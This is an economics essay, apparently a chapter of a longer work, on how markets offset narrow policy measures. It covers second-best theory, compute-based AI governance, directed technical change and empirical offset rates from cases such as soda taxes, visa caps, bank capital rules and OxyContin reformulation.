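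Governments can also act at a point in a supply chain where a few firms do something that nobody else can quickly take over. S is then close to zero, and officials have few firms to supervise. But this also affects harmless users, and it gives a lot of power to whoever controls that point. It also rewards anyone who builds a second source.

### The theory of the second best

Correcting one fault in a market can do harm if other faults remain. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a general proof in 1956 that when a government cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting another may make people better or worse off.

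Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, summarises their example of a small country that makes one good and imports two others, with the same tariff on both imports. If the tariff on one import has to stay and buyers treat all three goods as substitutes, the best tariff on the second import is lower than the first but above zero. Abolishing it, as free-trade principles suggest, would draw buyers away from the import that still has a tariff, which they already buy too little of. If people use the two imports together, the country should instead subsidise the second, because that also increases purchases of the first.

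The carbon policies above carry the same risk. Charging every plant for its pollution would reduce emissions, but an extra charge on domestic plants alone can increase them if dirtier foreign plants replace the lost production.

Yew-Kwang Ng argues that officials who don't know how an economy's faults interact should follow the ordinary rules anyway. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey replies that Ng's proof works only for an economy that was ideal until recently, and that officials who know nothing should leave things as they are. Lipsey still agrees with Ng that governments should tax heavy polluters without first understanding the whole economy, and he doesn't regard the second-best theorem as a case for general inaction.

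### Compute as a point of leverage

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea of acting on concentrated supply to AI. They argued that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI for four reasons:

- It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large data centres that use a great deal of power.
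- It is excludable: a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy.
- It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and measure their performance.
- Very few firms make it, and new ones cannot enter quickly.

They rated compute high on all four and did not rate data, algorithms or talent high on any. Concentration matters most for leakage. For example, the most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so suppliers that the intervention doesn't cover cannot replace them soon.

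Export controls on chips withhold compute, but many of the measures Sastry and colleagues discuss allow access to it on certain conditions. For example, cloud providers might have to report large training runs, or several parties might have to approve a risky one. Marshall's rules suggest that such conditions are easier to sustain than a ban on sales. If companies and countries feel they cannot do without AI, as the pessimists believe, developers will accept reporting rules to get chips, provided nobody sells comparable chips without such rules.

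The weak point is substitution. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, and that the compute they use can be cheaper and more spread out. They concluded, in a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that this makes AI development "somewhat less governable". They also warned about specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute, and about countries building their own supply chains.

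More recent critics focus on inference. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* discusses reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On some benchmarks, these models did as well as ordinary models of similar scale would have done with ten times the training compute. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by using more inference. The paper adds that outsiders can make a model more capable with better tools, often cheaply and in ways its developer did not foresee.

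Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, want to keep the existing checks on models and add rules for cloud providers, AI companies and the systems that others build on the models. *Beyond Training* (2026) also supports keeping the existing rules, and reports an emerging view that training-compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but not sufficient alone.

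These criticisms apply more to limits on training compute than to controls on chips, because inference also needs chips. A developer that trains less and uses more inference can stay under a training threshold but still has to get hardware. That hardware may become harder to detect, however. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord expects that rapid growth in inference for deployed models would reduce the need for power-intensive data centres.

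Another objection is that compute controls could concentrate power. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the properties that let governments control compute also make it easy for states and companies to keep it for themselves, and those who control it decide what gets built. Sastry and colleagues had already named concentration of power as a risk, and proposed exempting small-scale computing, periodically reviewing which chips the controls cover, and using them only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

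## The view that well-placed interventions are amplified

The leakage formula leaves out how inventors respond to a measure over ten or twenty years, and their response can strengthen the measure's effect. If a subsidy draws researchers to a technology, they make it better and cheaper, more people buy it, and the larger market makes further research more profitable. The offset rate is then negative. People who hold this view therefore look for interventions that start this process.

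### How inventors choose what to work on

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues worked out the theory for clean and dirty energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, an economy combines a clean input, such as solar power, with a dirty one, such as coal power. Workers produce each input with its own kind of machine, and every period scientists decide which kind to improve. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed percentage and earns the profit from it for one period.

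Scientists work in the sector where they expect more profit. The same percentage improvement adds more to a good machine than to a poor one, so they earn more by improving the technology that is already ahead. They also earn more in the larger sector, where more workers use the machines. Prices have the opposite effect, because the less advanced sector's input is scarcer and sells for more, which makes better machines for producing it more valuable.

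The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily users replace one input with the other, like r in the formula for derived demand. Let α be the share of machines in the cost of producing each input, and suppose scientists are equally likely to succeed in either sector. Apart from a small correction for research done in the current period,

profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = (clean quality ÷ dirty quality)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)).

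If ε is above 1, the exponent is positive, so scientists work on the leading technology and its lead grows. Economists call this path dependence. If ε is below 1, the exponent is negative, so scientists work on whichever technology is behind.

### A temporary subsidy with a lasting effect

With α = 1/3 and ε = 2.5, the exponent is 1. Suppose clean machines start at a quality of 50 and dirty ones at 100, and either kind improves by 10% a period when all scientists work on it. Clean research then pays half as much as dirty research. Without a subsidy, all scientists work on dirty machines, which reach a quality of 214 after eight periods, while clean machines stay at 50.

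Now suppose the government slightly more than doubles the profits from clean research with a subsidy. All the scientists switch, and clean machines improve to 55, 60.5 and so on. The subsidy can shrink as the gap closes, and after four periods a rate just above 37% is enough. After eight periods clean machines have reached 107, while dirty ones are still at 100. Clean research is now more profitable even without the subsidy, so the government can end it without the scientists switching back.

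| Dirty production | Start | After 4 periods | After 8 periods | After 16 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 76 | 120 | 186 | 429 |
| Subsidy for 4 periods | 76 | 69 | 112 | 273 |
| Subsidy for 8 periods | 76 | 69 | 62 | 45 |

If the government stops the subsidy after four periods, clean machines have only reached 73. Scientists go back to working on dirty machines, and dirty production starts growing again. The subsidy has delayed the development of dirty machines by four periods but hasn't changed the direction of research.

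We can express the amplification as an offset rate. We define the direct effect as what eight periods of subsidised research would achieve if scientists returned to dirty machines as soon as the subsidy ended. Dirty production after 16 periods would then be 164, which is 265 below its level without a subsidy. Because the scientists don't return, dirty production is actually 384 below that level. The market's response therefore adds 45% to the direct effect, which makes the offset rate −45%.

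The subsidy slows growth while scientists work on the weaker technology. After eight periods, total output is 207 with the subsidy and 264 without it. Delay makes the task harder. If the government waits eight periods to start, the subsidy has to begin at about 330% and last for 16 periods.

### Strong substitutes, weak substitutes and complements

A temporary subsidy is enough only when clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes, meaning ε is at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 in the example. Dirty production then stops growing in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this the realistic case for energy if people can store and transport renewable power efficiently.

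When clean and dirty inputs are weak substitutes, with ε between 1 and 1.5, a temporary subsidy still moves all research to clean machines. But better clean machines make the whole economy more productive, so it also uses more of the dirty input. If ε is 1.25, dirty production eventually grows by 1.6% per period even though nobody is improving dirty machines. The government then needs permanent regulation to prevent an environmental disaster.

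If ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, and producers need more of both to make more output. Scientists keep returning to whichever technology is behind, so a temporary subsidy doesn't change the long-run direction of research. Dirty production has to grow if the economy does, so disaster can be averted only if growth stops.

Easy substitution makes a narrow restriction leak, but it also makes a push towards an alternative more likely to sustain itself.

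Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a carbon tax with research subsidies. A tax alone could redirect research, but it would have to be high enough to cut current production by more than the pollution justifies. Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, explain why even a correct carbon price leaves too little clean research. The inventor of a better solar panel profits only until the patent expires or a rival overtakes the design, but much of the benefit comes later, when other people build on the invention. Improvements to coal plants bring more of their benefit immediately.

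Some of the model's assumptions favour amplification. The model fixes the number of scientists, so everyone who joins clean research leaves dirty research. If a subsidy attracts new people instead, dirty research may not fall. Path dependence is also weaker when knowledge spreads between the two technologies, since work on one then improves the other.

The model also treats the world as one economy. When only one country acts, a carbon tax can move dirty production abroad (leakage) and enlarge the market for dirty inventions there. In some of the models that Hémous and Olsen review, this larger market increases leakage, and in one the tax can raise global emissions. Clean research subsidies do better in that model because they can reduce emissions in both countries, especially if foreign firms can learn from the new inventions. In another model, the innovation response to the tax always reduces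 leakage.

### Fuel prices and car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested the theory on the car industry. They counted the patents of 3,412 firms from 1986 to 2005, including only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty.

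Fuel prices differ among countries largely because taxes do, and different carmakers sell in different countries. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each firm. If a firm had filed two thirds of its 1965–1985 patents in the United States and one third in Germany, American prices counted for two thirds of its average, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. Later inventions could not affect these weights.

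Firms facing 10% higher fuel prices filed about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. A firm with 10% more past clean inventions filed about 3% more clean patents. It also filed 2.7% more if other firms had 10% more past clean inventions in the countries where its inventors worked.

These results support both parts of the theory, but the feedback is weaker than in the 2012 model. If all stocks of clean inventions were 10% larger, clean patents would rise by only about 6%. A head start therefore attracts more research, but less than proportionally, and the effect of a temporary push could gradually fade. The estimates also come from comparing firms, so a fuel tax in every country might have a smaller effect if all carmakers then tried to hire the same battery engineers.

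Aghion and colleagues were surprised to find no clear effect of public research subsidies for clean transport. This result fits poorly with the theory, which recommends such subsidies. The evidence from the car industry is much stronger for steering by price than for steering by research subsidy.

### Shale gas as a cheaper middle option

A technology that is only partly clean can reduce harm at first and increase it later. American shale gas production rose more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018. Burning gas emits much less carbon than burning coal, so power plants that switched from coal to gas cut their emissions. But cheap gas also made it less profitable to invent better wind turbines and solar panels.

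Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, report that American inventors filed 2,955 green energy patents at home in 2009 and 860 in 2016. Across 32 countries from 1978 to 2016, they find that a 1% higher gas price was associated with a ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents about 0.25% higher, which they describe as a correlation. Other factors may have contributed to the American decline. For example, inventors may have run out of easy ideas, and cheap Chinese solar panels may have discouraged research, although American wind patents also fell. *Does the shale gas revolution hinder clean energy innovation?* (2026) presents as causal its estimate that the shale gas boom lowered the ratio of green to fossil-fuel electricity patents by 1.60.

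To estimate the long-run effect, Acemoglu and colleagues fitted a model to the American electricity sector. In the model, the boom first reduces emissions by about 4.5%, but by 2100 they are 30–35% higher than without it. If American policy had stayed as it was from 2006 to 2020, the country would never have completed the move to clean power. With the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy, the country does complete the move in the model, but still much later. This result assumes the support is permanent, and Congress cut many of the Act's tax credits in 2025.

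The forecast for 2100 depends on the model, but the mechanism is a problem for any measure that promotes a less harmful version of a harmful technology. An evaluation after five years would record the lower emissions but miss the research that the measure discouraged. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that with higher carbon taxes and larger green subsidies, the gas boom could have made people considerably better off.

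### Steering AI towards work for people

In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how governments could guide innovation, including AI, to raise demand for workers. They identify three properties that affect how good an innovation is for workers. The first is whether it complements labour, as a diagnostic tool does if it lets nurses treat more patients. The second is whether it helps workers with relatively low incomes, to whom an extra dollar is worth more. The third is labour's share in producing the goods involved.

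In their framework, steering is more valuable when the welfare state works badly, because wages are then the main way to get income to people who need it. As technology makes labour worth less, the value of steering rises at first, but past a certain threshold it falls and governments should rely more on redistribution.

For example, suppose steering raises wages by 10%, everyone also receives 10 in benefits, and an extra unit of income is worth a quarter as much when income doubles. At a wage of 40, steering adds 4 units to an income of 50. At a wage of 10, it adds only 1 unit, but the person's income is only 20, so the welfare gain is 56% larger than at 40. At a wage of 2, it adds just 0.2 units, and the gain is 13% smaller than at 40. Raising the benefit would then help much more than steering. Korinek and Stiglitz add that once labour has little economic value, steering should focus on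 human well-being instead of workers' productivity. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of *Steering Technological Progress* describes this as steering now while building new systems for the long term.

Markets may automate too much if no one steers them. Hémous and Olsen describe an argument by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation, like dirty energy, brings its benefits early, while the benefits of inventing new tasks for people come later. A firm that creates a new product also risks losing the profits to a competitor that automates it. Hémous and Olsen leave open whether governments should encourage or hinder automation.

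It is less clear that the market would amplify a push towards labour-using AI. Hémous, Olsen and two co-authors found that a 1% rise in low-skill wages increases automation patents by 2–4%. If steering raises those wages, it also raises the reward for replacing low-skill workers. This response would offset part of the measure's effect, so the government might have to keep intervening.

### Differential technology development

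In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader kind of steering, which he called differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. For example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before new biological weapons.

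Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which covers technologies that make a risky technology safer and technologies that can replace it. Since 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a related programme called d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which favours defences against pandemics, cyberattacks and other threats.

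These proposals assume, as the pessimists do, that most technologies will arrive eventually. Unlike Barnett and colleagues, they assume that the order can change. Although the four-period subsidy in the example above failed to redirect research permanently, it delayed dirty machines by four periods, which could be enough if a defence needs three periods.

Amplification is harder to count on. A safer technology that competes with a dangerous one for customers can start a self-sustaining shift away from it, as solar power can with coal. But a vaccine doesn't take customers from weapon makers, so somebody has to keep paying for it. An AI safety feature is closer to a complement, because buyers want it together with the AI system. And if the same discoveries make AI both safer and more capable, work on one will advance the other, which weakens path dependence.

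### The knowledge objection

All of this assumes that governments can tell which technologies deserve support. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* argues that they cannot. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964. Lasers now carry telephone calls, read bar codes and cut tissue in surgery. CRISPR, the gene-editing method, grew out of curiosity about repeated DNA sequences in bacteria.

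The essay applies the objection to "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity enough to create other jobs. Self-checkout machines are the usual example. To identify such a technology in advance, officials would have to predict whether workers will use it as a tool or lose their tasks to it, how much it will raise productivity, and whether other firms will hire as a result. They would also have to guess which later inventions might depend on it. Mechanical telephone switches put many American women out of work in the 20th century, and those who found new jobs tended to earn less. But later groups of young women found other work, and the switches led to modern digital networks. The Economic Innovation Group concludes that governments should help displaced workers without intervening in the technology.

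Shale gas supports the objection, since a government that wanted lower emissions in 2009 could easily have promoted gas. In the subsidy example, officials also have to know how far clean technology is behind and how easily it can replace dirty technology, or they may stop the subsidy too soon.

Advocates of steering can reply that governments don't have to choose individual inventions. A fuel tax raised the reward for every alternative to petrol, and carmakers decided whether to work on batteries, hybrids or hydrogen. Similarly, a government that taxes wages heavily and software lightly already favours automation, and it could change that balance without judging any particular AI product. Statisticians can already measure the income of the affected workers and labour's share in production, which are two of Korinek and Stiglitz's three criteria. The third, whether a new tool will complement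 workers or replace them, is harder to assess.

The Economic Innovation Group also acknowledges that public research money helped create the internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines, but it objects that grant officers do not try to predict effects on jobs. Grant officers do still have to choose among uncertain projects, and they can back several at once. They can also fund uses that private firms neglect without banning anything, which avoids the risk of blocking a technology that, like the laser, turns out to have uses nobody foresaw.

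This reply is strongest where officials can measure the harm, as they can with carbon. Nobody can measure how much work an AI model will replace, because one customer may use it to assist staff and another to dismiss them. A tax on computing would fall on both customers, while a tax that distinguished between them would bring back the knowledge problem. It would also give large AI companies, which know far more about their products than regulators do, a chance to shape the definitions in their own favour.

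## How easily activity moves to firms, places and products that are not covered

The three views disagree first about how much of a measure's effect markets offset. If markets undo narrow measures, careful studies should find offset rates close to 100%. If design matters, the rates should vary with what a measure leaves uncovered and how hard it is for people to switch to it.

Because uncovered people and firms respond too, the best studies keep a second comparison group that the measure can't reach.

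### Jobseekers competing for the same vacancies

In 2007 the French labour ministry began paying private agencies to help young graduates find lasting jobs. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crepon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this counselling created jobs or only changed who got them. The experiment covered nearly 30,000 jobseekers in 235 local labour markets. The researchers randomly assigned each market a share of eligible jobseekers who would be offered counselling (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose which jobseekers would get the offers. The 0% markets showed what would have happened without the programme.

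According to J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials, jobseekers who were offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than those in the same areas who were not. But those who were not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than jobseekers in areas with no counselling. Researchers would have judged the programme a success if they had not included the areas without counselling in the trial.

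The offer therefore left people only 0.4 points ahead of jobseekers in untouched areas, so displacement removed 84% of their apparent gain. If half the eligible jobseekers in an area get an offer, they gain 0.4 points and the other half lose 2.1, an average loss of 0.85 points across the area. Taken literally, that is an offset rate of about 170%. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the programme destroyed jobs, and Crepon and colleagues conclude only that it had very little net benefit. After a year, the 2.5-point gap between jobseekers with and without an offer had also disappeared.

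Only 35% of the jobseekers offered counselling enrolled, so most of the people the programme was meant to help faced stiffer competition without getting any help. Displacement was much larger where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive labour markets, jobseekers without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than similar jobseekers in areas without the programme. Counselling helps people compete for vacancies, so it does little to increase total hiring when vacancies are scarce.

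Paying for new positions can work better. Crepon and Premand studied a scheme in Côte d'Ivoire that placed young people in firms as formal apprentices. Each placement added 0.74 to 0.77 of a position, an offset rate of about 25%, because some firms would have taken apprentices anyway or took fewer apprentices of other kinds. That figure counts only apprenticeships. The young people also gave up other work, and their labour earnings fell by a quarter in the short term.

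### Shoppers near a city boundary

In January 2017 Philadelphia began taxing sweetened drinks, including diet ones, at 1.5 cents an ounce, about a dollar for a two-litre bottle. Seiler, Tuchman and Yao (2020), in *The Impact of Soda Taxes*, tracked sales at 357 stores in the city and 870 around it. Stores passed on 97% of the tax, which raised prices by 34%, and sales of taxed drinks in the city fell by 46%.

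Many of the missing customers had gone to stores outside the city. The average store up to two miles outside the city sold 64,000 more ounces a week, while the average city store sold 56,000 fewer. The increase shrank with distance and disappeared beyond six miles, so Seiler and colleagues used stores further out as their control group. Across the city and the six-mile ring around it, sales fell by only 22%, which means an offset rate of about 53%.

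The 22% estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the true net fall could plausibly be from about 2% to 41%. The result also depends on which stores researchers include. An earlier study covered only Pennsylvania stores within three miles of the city, leaving out New Jersey, and found about half as much shopping across the boundary.

Competition from untaxed stores can also hold prices down inside the city. *Spatial retail competition reduces the effects of soda taxes on price* (He and Balagtas, 2022) estimated that stores passed on only 80% of the tax and that sales fell by 32%. If so, the tax would have lost some of its effect even if no shoppers had driven to stores outside the city.

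Soda sales in the city fell by 43%, but sales elsewhere made up the whole loss. Sales of containers of 20 ounces or less fell by only 10% in the city, and hardly any of those lost sales moved elsewhere. People stock up on large bottles, but few will drive out of town for a drink they want now. When Seiler and colleagues included sales outside the city, demand for small and large containers was about equally sensitive to price, with an elasticity of about 0.6 for both. The difference in city sales therefore came mostly from how easily shoppers could avoid the tax on each size.

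Few people switched to untaxed drinks. Sales of bottled water didn't change measurably, and sales of natural juice rose by 9% from a small base. Shoppers apparently preferred to go a few miles for a cheaper bottle of the same soda than to buy a different drink in the same store.

Sales in the city also fell less in poorer neighbourhoods, probably because fewer residents could drive elsewhere. According to Seiler and colleagues' simulations, a tax over a larger area could raise more money and reduce sales further, because fewer people would be within reach of an untaxed store.

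### Research credits and work visas

Minnesota gave companies a tax credit for research in 1982, and by 2006 another 31 states had done the same. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* uses data from 1981 to 2004 to estimate how a state's tax rules affected research there and in other states. When a state's rules made research 1% cheaper, companies eventually did about 2.5% more of it there. When competing states made it 1% cheaper, research in the first state fell by about as much, so the two effects would roughly cancel if every state cut the cost at once.

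The offset rate is therefore about 100%. Given sampling error, Wilson's more precise estimates are consistent with a national increase of up to 0.4% for each 1% cut in cost. Since the increase within a state is 2.5%, the offset would still be at least 84%. Estimates that control separately for every year also show no national gain, but they are much less precise.

It is a little odd that companies would move research to cheaper places but do hardly any more of it when it becomes cheaper everywhere. Wilson notes that studies of the federal credit generally find a larger response, with a 1% fall in the cost of research increasing the amount of research by at least 1%. Some of that increase could be research moved from other countries, which he thinks large multinationals can do fairly easily.

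Activity can also move in response to restrictions on hiring. American firms use the H-1B visa to employ foreign graduates, often from American universities, for up to six years. The annual cap on new visas for private companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. In 2007 and 2008, so many firms applied at once that the government held lotteries to decide which of them could hire the people they wanted.

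Glennon (2019), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, matched visa records to confidential data on multinationals' foreign offices. Firms that lost more of their visa applications expanded faster abroad. They added about 0.3 foreign jobs for every position they couldn't fill, though a later version of the calculation gives 0.4. Glennon regards 0.3 as a lower bound because it leaves out offices in countries where a firm had none before, start-ups that planned from the beginning to hire abroad, and foreign multinationals.

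The growth was concentrated in Canada, India and China. Canada has looser visa rules and is close to many head offices, so a company that could not employ someone in the United States could send them to Vancouver or Toronto instead. In these cases, Glennon told Quartz, "it's likely to be the exact same person". But most multinationals did little. After the 2004 cut, the effect was clear only among the firms that relied most heavily on the visas, and it was stronger in firms that did a lot of research and in services that are easy to do remotely.

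Whether 30–40% counts as an offset depends on what the cap is for. If the aim is fewer foreign workers in the United States, jobs in Vancouver don't undo it. But if the aim is to get American graduates hired instead, the cap doesn't help them when a company moves a job abroad or leaves it unfilled.

### Banks under different regulators

A capital requirement limits how much of a bank's lending it can fund by borrowing, and shareholders' money has to cover the rest. From 1998 to 2007 the British regulator set a separate minimum for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23% of risk-weighted assets. It based these decisions mostly on banks' organisation and systems. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that changes in bad loans didn't predict the decisions. This let them treat changes in the minimum as something close to an experiment.

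Banks that had to hold more capital lent less. But 173 of the 277 banks in the study were branches of foreign banks, regulated by their home countries, where the minimum capital requirement was typically 8%. Aiyar and colleagues worked out which industries each branch lent to, and how much stricter the rules had become for locally regulated banks lending to the same industries. When those banks' lending grew 1 percentage point more slowly, the branch's lending grew about 3 points faster.

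Foreign branches lend less in total than regulated banks, so they replaced only about a third of the lost credit. That figure doesn't include companies that issued bonds or borrowed directly from abroad. Still, a foreign branch can't take over every customer, because lending to small firms often depends on local knowledge that doesn't appear in a firm's accounts, and a new lender needs time to acquire it.

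One remedy would be to require foreign banks to turn their branches into subsidiaries, which British rules do cover. In a companion study, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) argue that this would not solve the problem. Some banks did move loans within their own group, but much of the leakage came from competition between unrelated banks. They recommend international cooperation instead. The later Basel III agreement provides some of this. When a country raises its extra capital buffer during a credit boom, foreign regulators apply the increase to their own banks' loans there, up to a limit.

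### Factories and carbon prices

Many people expected the European Union's carbon price to drive heavy industry abroad. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 modelling studies of climate policies that cover only some countries. Most forecast leakage between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%.

Researchers who looked for leakage after the EU emissions trading system began have found little evidence of it. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and four co-authors examined where more than a thousand multinationals produced their emissions between 2007 and 2014, and found no sign that the system had shifted emissions out of Europe. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers inside and outside the system, and found that those inside cut their emissions by around 15% without producing less or buying more from unregulated suppliers.

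These results are good evidence about the policy Europe had. For most of those years a permit cost less than €20, and the EU gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave. Permits have since become several times more expensive, and in 2026 the EU began to replace the free ones with a charge on imports. A steelworks also lasts for decades, so a company may respond to a carbon price by deciding not to renew a plant, long after such a study has ended.

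The leakage estimate for electricity under the Dutch price floor is much higher, at 85%, because a power plant in the next country can serve the same customers over existing wires on the same day.

### Washing machines

Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot (2020) studied a series of American duties on washing machines. In 2012 the United States put duties on machines from South Korea and Mexico, after the American manufacturer Whirlpool complained of unfairly low prices. Samsung and LG moved production for American customers to China. When the United States put duties on Chinese machines in 2016, the two companies moved production again, to Thailand and Vietnam. These first two rounds of duties did little to raise prices in American shops.

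In 2018 the US government put a tariff on washing machines from nearly every country, and the price of washers rose by about 12%. Dryers weren't subject to the tariff, but their prices rose by a similar amount, because people often buy the two together and retailers could spread the cost across both. Samsung and LG also started production in South Carolina and Tennessee.

Single-country duties had an offset rate near 100% when judged by whether they kept imports out, though nobody has estimated an exact figure. The broad tariff was harder to avoid and did have an effect, but that doesn't make it a good policy. Flaaen and his co-authors calculated that it created about 1,800 jobs, at a cost to consumers of more than $800,000 a year for each.

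### A more dangerous substitute

OxyContin is a strong prescription painkiller that many Americans misused by crushing the pills to release the whole dose at once. In August 2010, its manufacturer replaced it with a version that is hard to crush. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) compared states where misuse had been common with states where it had been rarer. Misuse fell most in the states where it had been most common, as expected if the new pills worked. But heroin deaths also rose most in those states, starting soon after the change.

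Alpert and her co-authors found no clear reduction in overdose deaths overall. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power used a different method and found one additional heroin death for each prescription opioid death that reformulated OxyContin prevented. That is an offset rate of about 100% in deaths, even though the reformulation succeeded in reducing OxyContin misuse.

Even if only a minority of the people who stopped misusing OxyContin switched to heroin, the harm to them could cancel the benefit from everyone who stopped. Heroin has no fixed dose and kills a larger share of its users. The harm may have grown later, when dealers began mixing heroin with the far stronger drug fentanyl.

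### Data centres that move, and threats to move them

An AI data centre delivers its output by cable, so in principle a developer can build one almost anywhere with land and electricity. Companies often warn that a project will move to the next county or state if it is refused permission or loses a tax exemption. They can say this whether or not they would move, so evidence of displacement has to show that a measure stopped a project and that someone then built it, or equivalent capacity, elsewhere.

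Before the AI boom, Microsoft moved a cloud service out of Washington State in response to a narrow tax change. In late 2007 the state's attorney general ruled that data centres didn't qualify for a sales-tax exemption meant for manufacturers. In 2009 Microsoft announced that it was moving its new Azure service elsewhere, and gave the tax change as its reason. The legislature passed an exemption the following year, and Microsoft resumed building there. Microsoft may also have had reasons for the move that it didn't make public.

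Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, had almost no data centres in 2021 and hundreds of megawatts of capacity a few years later. Much of this capacity served companies that would otherwise have wanted to be in Singapore. But Johor also had cheap land and power when demand for AI computing took off, so part of the growth would have happened anyway, and no one can calculate an offset rate from these capacity figures.

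A project can also get around a refusal without moving. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project access to city water. The developer kept the site, which lies outside the city limits, and changed the design to use air cooling. The vote therefore largely worked as a way to save water but not as a way to keep the data centre away, and air cooling generally uses more electricity.

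Other cases show only that a project stopped in one place. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis in September 2025, shortly before a vote it was likely to lose. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, the following month and said it would look for another in the region, but that does not yet show that the project moved. Counting every cancelled project as one that moved would assume an offset rate of 100%, while counting only announced replacements would miss companies that quietly expand existing sites.

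Tax exemptions have the same problem. In 2019 the Virginia legislature's audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by data-centre companies with an exemption would not have come to the state without it. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed research on business incentives in general and estimated that they change between 2% and 25% of decisions. Data centres may well be more sensitive to exemptions than the average business, because their owners replace expensive equipment every few years and would otherwise pay sales tax on it each time. Even if Virginia's figure is right, it measures only the state's gain. Going by Wilson's evidence on research credits, most of that investment could have come from other states.

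Electricity is the main reason to doubt that developers can always replace a site quickly. A large data centre may wait years for a grid connection, and a company that loses a connected site can't simply buy another. In the leakage formula, this makes S small for a few years, until utilities build more capacity. The delay doesn't matter to a town that wants less noise, but it is most of what a local refusal can achieve for anyone who hopes to slow AI by blocking data centres.

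### What separates high rates from low ones

| Measure | What moved | Offset rate | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job counselling, France | Jobs, from people without an offer to people with one | 84% for those with an offer; perhaps above 100% for an area | Small effects, gone after a year |
| Apprenticeships, Côte d'Ivoire | Places that firms would have filled anyway | 23–26% | Leaves out other work that apprentices gave up |
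| Drinks tax, Philadelphia | Shopping, to stores outside the city | 53% overall; about 100% for soda; 4% for small containers | Wide margin of error |
| State research tax credits | Company research, from other states | About 100% | Depends on how well the model separates tax changes from national trends |
| H-1B visa limits | Skilled jobs, to foreign offices | 30–40% | Probably too low |
| Bank capital rules, UK | Loans, to foreign branches | About 33% | Leaves out bonds and loans from abroad |
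| Carbon price, EU | Industrial emissions, to other countries | 5–25% in models of such policies; none detected | Low prices and free permits |
| Washing-machine duties on single countries | Factories, to the next country | Near 100% | Inferred from trade and prices |
| OxyContin reformulation | Drug use, to heroin | About 100%, in deaths | Other changes in the drug trade |

These rates don't support a general rule about whether markets undo narrow measures. An average wouldn't mean much either, because economists like to study measures that are obviously easy to avoid, such as those that stop at a city boundary in the middle of a suburb. The table therefore probably contains more high rates than a random sample of policies would.

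Comparisons within a single study are more useful, because the people and the policy stay the same. Soda and small bottles faced the same tax in the same shops. The French counsellors offered the same service in slack and tight labour markets. Samsung and LG faced American duties first on one or two countries and then on nearly all of them. In each case, the offset was high when somebody could get almost the same thing from an uncovered source at little extra cost, and it fell when that source was too far away, too small or no longer exempt.

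Activity also moves more easily when the people or firms affected already have ties outside the area covered. Commuters can shop on their way home, and city stores in areas with many commuters lost more of their sales than stores in areas with few. A multinational with an office in Toronto can quickly employ a rejected visa applicant there, while a firm that operates only in the United States has to set up a foreign business first. The largest AI companies have offices and rented computing capacity in many countries, so they resemble the multinationals more than the domestic firms.

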